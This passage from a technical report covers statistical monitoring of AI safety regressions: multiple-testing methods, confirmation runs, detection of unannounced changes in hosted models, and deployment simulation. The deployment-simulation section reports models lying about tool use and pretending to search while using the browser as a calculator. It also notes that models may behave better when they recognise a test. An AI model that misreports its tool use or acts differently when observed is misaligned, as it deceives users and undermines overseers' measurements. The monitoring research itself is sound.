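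Thresholds that ignore sample size also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed. At the same fixed threshold, the population stability index, a common industry measure, gave an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200. The published counts for other detectors are identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

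### Controlling the share of false alarms

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The team ranks the week's 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 5% / 40, and flags the first k charts. When only one rate has changed, the procedure is almost the same as Bonferroni. When ten rates have each worsened by 4.5 points, it flags about six of them, while Bonferroni flags about four.

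This procedure handles one week at a time. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for tests that keep arriving. The simplest is alpha-spending, which divides a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm among all future tests. Because the shares must add up to 5%, later tests get very small shares. If each week's share is inversely proportional to the square of the week number, the limits after a year are 5.1 standard errors from the centre line, and the chance of catching the 4.5-point change in one rate in the following week is 1.6%.

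Alpha-investing is designed to avoid this decline. Each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery restores some, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as discoveries keep coming. That suits a company running thousands of website experiments, many of which produce discoveries. A safety chart may go a year without one, and its budget would shrink the whole time, leaving the chart least sensitive when a regression occurred.

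Weekly readings compared with one baseline also fail to meet the conditions for these methods' guarantees, because an error in the baseline affects every later test. The guarantees originally required independent tests, and *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence between tests that are close together.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that any chart with a finite average run length will eventually give a false alarm on an unchanged system. If the team reports its results at that moment, all its discoveries are false, no matter how long it waited. The paper proposes limiting the error divided by the expected monitoring time, which it calls "error over patience". A team that accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an average of 50 weeks would set the limit at 0.002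 per week. This also guarantees an average of at least 500 weeks before the first false alarm on any metric.

Their method runs an e-detector on each chart, so evidence accumulates from week to week. With 40 charts and a limit of 0.002, a single changed chart is flagged once its accumulated evidence reaches 20,000, but if ten charts have changed, each needs only 2,000. In the shared example, an e-detector tuned to a 4.5-point change would flag a single worsened rate in roughly three weeks, compared with about seven for fixed limits with the same 500-week average.

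### One chart for everything

Hotelling's T² chart combines all 40 readings into one number. If the readings are independent, it measures each reading's distance from its centre line in standard errors, squares the distances and adds them. If some readings usually rise and fall together, the formula uses their correlations to avoid counting the same movement twice.

When nothing is wrong, the total averages 40 and has a standard deviation of about nine. A three-standard-error change in one rate adds only nine on average, so random variation in the other 39 can easily hide it. But if every rate worsens by one standard error, the total rises by 40 and the chart almost always gives an alarm, even though most of the separate charts would look normal that week.

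A chart that combines all the metrics needs a long baseline. Forty metrics have 820 variances and covariances to estimate, and the chart's statistic can't be calculated with fewer than 41 baseline runs. An alarm on the combined chart also doesn't show which metric changed. Bzik suggests keeping the individual charts, with limits wider than three sigma, alongside any combined chart.

### Confirmation runs

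In a confirmation run, the team repeats a suspicious test with fresh responses and raises an alarm only if the second result is also bad. Two independent readings rarely both cross a limit by chance, so both limits can be much tighter. In the example, a reading more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre line triggers a repeat, and the alarm requires a second reading beyond the same limit. If the underlying rate has not changed, the probability of a false alarm is 2 × 0.025², or 0.125%, exactly the Bonferroni rate. If the rate has worsened by 4.5 points, one reading crosses the limit 85% of the time, and two in a row do so 72% of the time.

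This is the best all-round method in the table. On average the team repeats two of the 40 tests each week, which adds 5% to the number of prompts. Using those extra prompts to make the tests slightly larger would make almost no difference. Klein's two-in-a-row rule works on the same principle, but the second reading comes a week later.

The reading from a confirmation run has to be judged on its own, because averaging it with the first reading would bring back the chance fluctuation that may have triggered the repeat. A confirmation run can't rule out a fault that lasts for both runs, such as a changed judge or an overloaded server. A paired run of the previous version would help detect such a fault.

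### Setting limits by cost

The table of methods treats every metric alike, but a missed rise in weapons instructions matters more than a missed rise in unnecessary refusals. For each metric, a team can estimate

yearly cost = false alarms × cost of each + regressions × weeks until detection × harm per week

Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate and another $15,000 because it delays a release. Each metric has one real regression every two years, worth two standard errors. The harm per week of an undetected regression is $100,000 for a severe metric, $5,000 for a moderate one and $200 for a mild one. These figures are invented, and the last three columns give the yearly cost per metric in thousands of dollars:

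| Limits, in standard errors | False alarms a year | Weeks until detection | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 147 | 52 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 175 | 21 | 13 |
| 3.0 | 0.14 | 6.3 | 318 | 19 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 0.02 | 15 | 749 | 38 | 2.0 |

Losses are lowest with limits of 2.0 sigma for the severe metric, 3.0 for the moderate one and 3.5 for the mild one. Using three-sigma limits everywhere would more than double the loss for the severe metric. These harms can't be estimated precisely, but rough estimates are enough to choose the limits. If the true harm for the severe metric were half or double the estimate, the best of the four limits would still be 2.0 or 2.5.

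Tight limits on severe metrics will produce most of the team's false alarms, so confirmation runs are most useful for these metrics. With both limits at 1.5 standard errors, a confirmation run would cut the severe metric's cost from $147,000 to about $114,000, plus the cost of about seven extra test runs a year.

Halme and Koivunen review the theory behind such calculations in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev studied how to minimize the chance of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty per unit of delay. He showed that if a change that hasn't happened yet is equally likely at every step, the best rule is to raise an alarm once the probability that it has happened passes a threshold. With model updates, a change is more likely just after a release, so weaker evidence should be enough for an alarm then.

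The harm from delay can also compound, for example when a working jailbreak spreads among users. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the CUSUM for this case that adds a small constant to the sum at every reading. If each week of delay is 10% more harmful than the last, the constant is ln 1.1, or about 0.095.

### Charting refusal and over-refusal together

Many of the 40 charts track pairs of metrics that tend to move together. For example, making a model more cautious usually raises its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as the experiment that added refusal-promoting signals to a model's internal activity showed. Separate charts can miss such a change when both rates move moderately. When both cross their limits, the team gets two alarms for one cause and may try to fix one rate in a way that worsens the other.

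Reading the two rates together gives a better idea of what has happened:

| | Harmless refusals fall | Harmless refusals rise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful refusals rise | Better at telling requests apart | More cautious overall |
| Harmful refusals fall | Less cautious overall | Worse at telling requests apart, or a faulty test |

A team can chart these two kinds of change directly. Let h and b be the distances of the harmful and harmless refusal rates from their centre lines, in standard errors. Then

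caution = (h + b) / √2

discrimination = (h − b) / √2

If the two rates have independent noise, each score has a standard error of one, so ordinary three-sigma limits apply. Suppose an update in the shared example lowers both refusal rates by 3 points, which is two standard errors each. The caution chart has a 43% chance of signaling in the first week, compared with a 29% chance that at least one of the two separate charts does.

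The new charts are worse at detecting a change in only one rate. If harmful refusals fall by 4.5 points and harmless ones stay the same, the new charts have a 34% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 50% for a separate chart. The choice depends on which kind of regression the team expects. Retuning a classifier's threshold would normally change both rates, while a new jailbreak may affect only harmful requests.

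### Alarm fatigue

People respond less to alarms that are usually false. In a 2014 study, Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, counted alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Reviewers examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 89% of them false. In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the more alarms had needed no action in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

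Evidence from machine learning supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that repeated alerts with no clear action reduce trust and sometimes lead teams to ignore or disable their monitors. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found that only nine of the 78 sources presenting a monitoring method or tool evaluated it in live use.

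Some evidence suggests that frequent false alarms are not always a problem. Klein mentions an industrial team that used a rule with a false alarm about every 92 readings and did not report it as a problem. A safety team with six false alarms a year also works in very different conditions from those of an intensive-care ward. But a developer that runs the 40 charts on 20 builds a day would get about two false alarms a day, and its engineers could soon learn to dismiss them.

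Computer security teams also handle large numbers of alerts, and have tried raising fewer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes systems that add up the risk from many small events involving the same user or machine, and alert an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. A CUSUM does something similar with test results. An alert can also save work if it includes the result of the confirmation run, a list of what the developer changed since the last good reading, and the responses whose labels flipped.

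## Detecting unannounced changes in hosted models

A developer that gets an alarm can look up what it changed since the last good reading. Outsiders who use a model through an API (a programming interface) can't do this, because the provider can change any part of the system without telling them. They can still repeat a safety test and chart the refusal rate. They can also watch for any change in the model's output, which costs far less but doesn't show whether the change matters for safety.

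### The BioTIER reruns

Some of the best public evidence of unannounced safety changes comes from a biology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. The researchers sent each prompt ten times, for 5,420 responses per model. They counted a refusal if the API reported that a filter had blocked the request. Otherwise, a jury of three small models voted on whether the response contained the specific substance the prompt asked for. The jury reached consensus on about 96% of the responses it graded.

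Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and June 2026. On 2 July they reran four of them with the same prompts and grading:

| Model | First run | Refusal rate, first run | Refusal rate, 2 July | Change, in points | Three standard errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 | 3.3 |
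| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 | 1.5 |

The last column applies the binomial formula to the 3,980 responses in each run. If anything, this overstates sampling noise when the prompts repeat. Three of the four changes are far too large for sampling noise to explain. On the 144 harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores.

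The jury members are also hosted models, so one of them could have changed between May and July. That is unlikely to explain these results, because a stricter or more lenient jury would probably have moved the models in the same direction and affected the harmless prompts too. Relabelling stored responses from May would settle the question.

For Gemini, at least, the type of refusal suggests a cause. Some APIs return a code when a filter blocks a request, so testers can count these blocks separately from refusals that the model writes. None of Gemini's refusals in May were blocks of this kind, but almost all of them were in July. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) interprets this as a new or stricter filter around the model rather than a change in the model's own behaviour. The model may have changed as well, but testers can't see how it would have responded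 to the blocked requests.

Charts of these scores should plot the blocks as a separate series. This helps with diagnosis and guards against a quirk in the grading, which counts an empty response with no visible reasoning as a refusal. If a faulty server started returning blanks, the refusal rate would rise and the model would appear safer.

### Control limits for an outsider

Suppose an outsider had started a chart for GPT-5.5 in May, with the centre line at 67.2%. The p-chart formula gives these limits for four sizes of test:

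| Test | Responses | Standard error, in points | Control limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 prompts, ten responses each | 3,980 | 0.74 | 65.0% to 69.4% |
| 398 prompts, one response each | 398 | 2.35 | 60.1% to 74.3% |
| 40 prompts, ten responses each | 400 | 2.35 | 60.2% to 74.2% |
| 40 prompts, one response each | 40 | 7.42 | 44.9% to 89.5% |

July's refusal rate of 52.3% is outside the first three sets of limits but inside the last. If the true rate had fallen that far, a test of 40 prompts sent once would have had only about a 14% chance of raising an alarm on the first run.

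Sending 398 prompts once is better for finding safety regressions than sending 40 prompts ten times, although both take about 400 requests and give equally narrow limits. BioTIER's high-risk prompts cover 29 themes, so a set of 40 would have little more than one prompt per theme and could easily miss a change that affected only one theme.

All these limits treat 67.2% as the true long-run rate, although it is a single noisy reading. Allowing for that noise widens the limits by about 40%. A harder problem is that one reading can't show how much the results vary from day to day.

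Two readings give little basis for setting control limits. If the outsider had used GPT-5.5's two readings as a baseline and set limits from the difference between them, the limits would have been about 20% and 99%, wide enough to hide almost any regression. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives limits of 94.7% and 95.2%, so narrow that sampling noise alone might put almost half of runs outside them. If readings are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from two of them runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

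On the numbers alone, the July reruns could not rule out large day-to-day variation. A standard deviation of 3.5 points between days would put GPT-5.5's fall within three standard errors, and 6.6 points would do the same for Gemini's rise. Such values are conceivable, since Messing gives a figure of up to nine points for infrastructure differences, although that figure concerns accuracy, not refusals. The best argument against this explanation is Gemini's switch from written refusals to blocks, which ordinary noise would not produce. Marshall and colleagues also report changes in the mix of written refusals and blocks for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, but these were less striking.

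An outsider with a limited budget would do better to spread the responses over time. Ten weekly runs with one response per prompt cost the same as one run with ten responses per prompt. The weekly runs would almost certainly catch a fall as large as GPT-5.5's in the first run after it happened, and they would also show how much the readings vary from week to week.

### What regular tracking added

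SecureBio began running BioTIER regularly in autumn 2026. Most models' scores were steady between early October and early November, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs is small. This strengthens the evidence that the May-to-July changes were real, although most of the models in the autumn series are different.

Two models did change. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 62.7% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 43.3% on 5 November, while its refusal rate on the high-risk prompts stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Both drops would exceed three standard errors even if SecureBio had collected only one response per prompt.

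SecureBio traced both changes to the number of interface-level blocks. A statement from Anthropic also gives some confirmation for Opus 5.5. Four days after the second reading, the company wrote in a model card for two newer models that it had "continued to reduce false positives for our safety classifiers" since an earlier release.

Frequent testing also narrows the date of a change. The rise in Opus 5.5's score happened within a seven-day window, while Gemini's could have happened at any time in a 52-day window. A short window makes it much easier to match a change to an announcement, an outage or a new release.

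### Log-probability tracking

Even with one response per prompt, a BioTIER run takes 542 requests, which is too many for hourly checks on hundreds of models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier project that ran an ordinary benchmark on five models four times a day. The project cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

Their own method needs only one token of output per request. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers contain much more information than the token itself. They also vary slightly between identical requests, because of the same batching and hardware effects that flip labels at temperature zero, so a simple check for equality would raise alarms constantly. The method compares averages instead:

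1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the listed log probabilities. Repeat this several times before and after the suspected change.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.

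In symbols, for m tokens,

S = (1/m) × Σ |average before − average after|

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before and −0.8, −1.0 and −3.4 after. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so S is 0.3.

Whether an S of 0.3 is large depends on how much an endpoint's responses vary by chance, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. A permutation test estimates this variation from the same data. It pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates S. After many random splits, the p-value is the share that gave an S at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the real S should be typical of those from the random splits.

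Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models, some changed by as little as a single step of further training on one conversation. Given one comparison with a change and one without, the method assigned the higher S to the one with the change about 92% of the time. A test with 100 algebra questions did so 88% of the time, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method's main advantage over that test is price. At GPT-4.1's rates, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

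### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

In live monitoring, the permutation test may report a change even though the model is the same. For example, if a server is busier on Tuesday than on Monday, the two days' responses can differ systematically. Hourly checks would create many opportunities for such errors.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule in their field study. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they calculated S between two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They recorded a change only if S was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the mean of that endpoint's recent S values.

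The large number of readings helps justify a limit of twelve standard deviations instead of the usual three. Monitoring covered a combined 42.8 years across the endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly readings. Even if the readings had been independent and normally distributed, an upper limit of three standard deviations would have given about 500 false alarms. Consecutive windows share almost all their responses, so the readings were not independent, and a normal curve cannot give the real false-alarm rate.

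The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which outside companies often host and which users might expect to be stable. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from providers, there is no way to know how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed.

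A test that compares adjacent days would probably miss gradual changes. If a provider moved traffic to a new version over a week, each day would differ only slightly from the one before. A CUSUM could add up those small differences, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it with an old version of the model, though this might damage its reputation.

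### Tests that need only text

Most APIs return only text, and an ordinary prompt at temperature zero gives almost no information about small changes to the model, because the most probable token usually stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, instead search for prompts on which the two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied. On these "border inputs", tiny calculation errors determine which token the model outputs, so the output varies even at temperature zero. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token every time.

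The method finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping the ones that give different answers. It then collects 50 reference responses for each of five border inputs. A later check collects three new responses to each and measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If a prompt's responses go from an even split between two tokens to only one of them, the distance is 0.5.

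For a prompt with an even split, three responses agree by chance a quarter of the time. But the chance that this happens for all five prompts in one check is 1 in 1,024, so the average distance rarely reaches 0.5 unless something has changed.

In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched a public changelog entry from the provider Together AI, which announced that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This match is rare direct evidence that such a test can find a real change. The four-day rule filters out brief disturbances, but it also delays every alarm.

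The cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices, varies widely:

| Test | What the tester compares | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token from each of five prompts | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | $146 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 questions | $332 |

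Border inputs don't exist for every endpoint. In a larger search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one for 78%.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a different regularity. When people ask a model to pick a random number, letter or colour, it has favourites, and these differ between models. Their test sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from what a shared distribution would produce, gives one p-value per question. The five then go into a single statistic:

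T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

Before averaging, a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0 and a p-value of 0.001 becomes 318. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, so strong evidence from one question is enough to detect a change even when the others provide none.

Miao and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model. For the four models in their cost analysis, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. The analysis used a 5% significance level, which may suit a single audit, but a customer who repeated the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged model.

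An older approach requires far more text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, not only their averages, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. Most of the models they studied have since been retired, and the one-token methods now make frequent monitoring much cheaper.

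### A changed model is not necessarily less safe

None of these change tests measures safety. An alarm from log-probability tracking could come from a new safety filter in the system prompt, a faster graphics processor or a different model. On one endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration around a model could trigger their test even when the model was the same. The test alone can't identify the cause.

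The opposite error, in which a change test misses a decline in safety, is more dangerous. It can happen because many safeguards are outside the model. If a provider loosened a classifier that screens biology requests, the model's response to the letter "x" would not change. SecureBio traced the change in Grok 4.7 to these outer safeguards, so log-probability tracking would probably have missed it.

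Change tests are still useful alongside a safety test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest running theirs frequently and investigating more fully when it raises an alarm. An outsider could check a model every hour and rerun BioTIER, or a smaller test, whenever the output shifts. Change tests can miss changes to classifiers, so the safety test also has to run on a regular schedule.

A change test that detects no change can also help an outsider check that a baseline comes from a single system. If log probabilities stay stable while the outsider collects 20 weekly refusal rates, the model probably didn't change. A steady share of interface-level blocks is some evidence that the filters didn't change either.

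### Trackers that test each release once

Most public safety trackers compare models with each other rather than following one model over time. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new release and publishes one report per model. Its November report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives a 2.9% chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds.

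*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. In the first round, published in July, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The Gemini result is a useful check on BioTIER, which had just recorded a 28-point rise in Gemini's refusals. BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks, so a model can refuse direct requests far more often and still be cheap to jailbreak.

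These trackers are useful for choosing between models at a particular time because every model faces similar tests, but their results can go out of date even without a new release. In May, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER's high-risk prompts was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. By July, it was 21 points lower. A tracker that had tested both models only in May would still have ranked GPT-5.5 higher in July.

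Retesting every model in full would be expensive. One full round of BioTIER on all 52 models takes about 280,000 responses, and tests with skilled human attackers cost far more per result. A tracker could instead retest a few widely used models every week with a fixed subset of its prompts, and save the full test for new releases and models whose scores have changed. Gray Swan already puts a measurement date on its charts, which at least lets readers see how old a score is.

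## Finding regressions in production and tracing their cause

Unlike outsiders, a developer can see what real users ask after a release and how the system answers. The developer can label a sample of these conversations and chart the share of harmful replies. It can also keep sending its fixed test prompts to the live system, and count complaints and thumbs-down ratings. Complaints help find faults that annoy people, but a user who asks for something harmful and gets it has no reason to complain.

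Real conversations cover far more situations than any test set. But they are harder to chart because users change as well as models. The rate of harassing replies may rise because the model got worse, or because more people asked for insults that week.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI separates these two causes by having a new model answer old conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

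1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a judge model label each reply for categories such as harassment and self-harm.
4. Use the share of replies in each category as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

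In April 2026, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 and estimated that, without OpenAI's other safeguards, about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potential harassment. OpenAI warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases, since replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself did not reproduce the rates in real traffic.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from several traditional evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so its behaviour with users could get worse without any change on the test chart.

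The sample leaves out a lot of traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and excluded business accounts, API customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also puts the practical floor for detecting rare failures at about one in 200,000 messages.

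### Forecasts compared with real traffic

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results. These are some of the rates per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
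| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold rise. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change. However, they were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these larger changes matter most.

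The method was better at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, two of them analysed in hindsight, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least that factor. The simulations got the direction right for 12 of them, while OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts, which supply the scores in its system cards, got it right for seven. Three of those tests' six misses were on extremism, where they had recorded no unsafe responses from any model and so could not show a change.

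Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulation but can't control what users will ask next month.

Real traffic also varies too much for ordinary control limits. If a weekly sample of 100,000 turns contained an average of 56 cases of harassment, the binomial limits would be 34 and 78. But Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more over the life of one model than it changed between that model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of the variation within a model's life. A team charting production rates will therefore need wider limits, such as Laney's, which may hide a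 moderate regression.

In July 2026, OpenAI avoided some of this variation by comparing two simulations. It replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the users and the simulation's flaws were the same for both. The rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate of bad mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both changes were significant at the 10% level. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be a false alarm.

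The same card gives a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% below April's figure of 56 for GPT-5.5. Almost all of that drop must come from changes in the measurement, because the direct comparison found no significant change in harassment, even though it was sensitive enough to detect a rise of about 20 per 100,000 in sexual content. OpenAI acknowledged that it had changed its simulation too much to fairly check April's forecasts against real traffic.

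### A fault in 0.8% of requests

Developers rarely publish detailed accounts of how they missed a regression. Two of the best come from Anthropic. Both concern the quality of Claude's answers, not safety, and neither reports any change in refusals or in how often attacks succeed. They are still useful here because a safety fault could spread through the same systems and go unnoticed for the same reasons.

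Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

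Two other bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler fault, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. Because the three bugs had different symptoms and affected different platforms, the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared.

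Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups of users first. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

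A small fault is hard to see in an overall rate even when it is severe for the people affected. Suppose a safety fault affects 0.8% of traffic and makes the system fail half the time, compared with 1% elsewhere. The overall failure rate is

0.008 × 50% + 0.992 × 1% = 1.4%

A failure rate of 1.4% has only a 2.3% chance per run of triggering an alarm on the earlier 200-prompt chart, which alarms at seven failures, so the average wait would be about 44 runs. If the fault spread to 16% of traffic, the overall failure rate would be 8.8% and an alarm would be almost certain, but only if the team ran its test while the fault was that widespread.

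Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again. The same could happen to a test program if the router treated its requests as a single conversation. Nearly all its runs would then look normal, but an occasional run would look very bad, and a team might well dismiss it as a glitch.

### Splitting charts by server, product and version

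A developer can avoid dilution by charting each part of the system separately. Suppose there are ten groups of servers, and the faulty group handles 0.8% of traffic. The developer sends 20 of the 200 prompts to each group, instead of letting the router distribute them, and raises an alarm if any group has four or more failures. This rule would detect the fault in the first run 99.9% of the time. The chance of a false alarm would be 0.04% per run, about a tenth of the ordinary chart's.

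The split charts are poor at detecting a small change that affects every server. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2% everywhere, the split charts would have only a 0.6% chance of raising an alarm per run, compared with 11% for the combined chart. The team should therefore also keep the combined chart, which needs no extra prompts.

Testing each server group directly can still miss a routing fault, because the test bypasses the router. To find one, the team has to send prompts through the router and record which server answered. It would need about 2,500 requests to get 20 responses from servers that receive 0.8% of traffic. Labelled samples of real conversations can supply that many if the developer records which server produced each response. After the 2025 incidents, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like this.

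Splitting by product and version matters for the same reason. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool, under the same name. A single chart for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have mixed data from two models.

A chart that combines products can also change when each product's rate stays the same. Suppose 0.5% of app replies and 2% of API replies are harmful. If the API's share of traffic grows from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 0.8% to 1.1%, although neither product has become less safe.

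Anthropic offers Claude through three main channels and on three types of hardware, so splitting 40 charts by both could produce up to 360. At three-sigma limits, these would give about 50 false alarms a year, and a team would need wider limits or confirmation runs. It could also split only the charts for its most severe harms, and split the others after an alarm.

### A prompt change that passed weeks of tests

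The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes in spring 2026 that made Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, worse for some users. Each got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had detected a slight loss of quality, which it judged acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The measurements had worked, but the specification of how much loss was acceptable was wrong.

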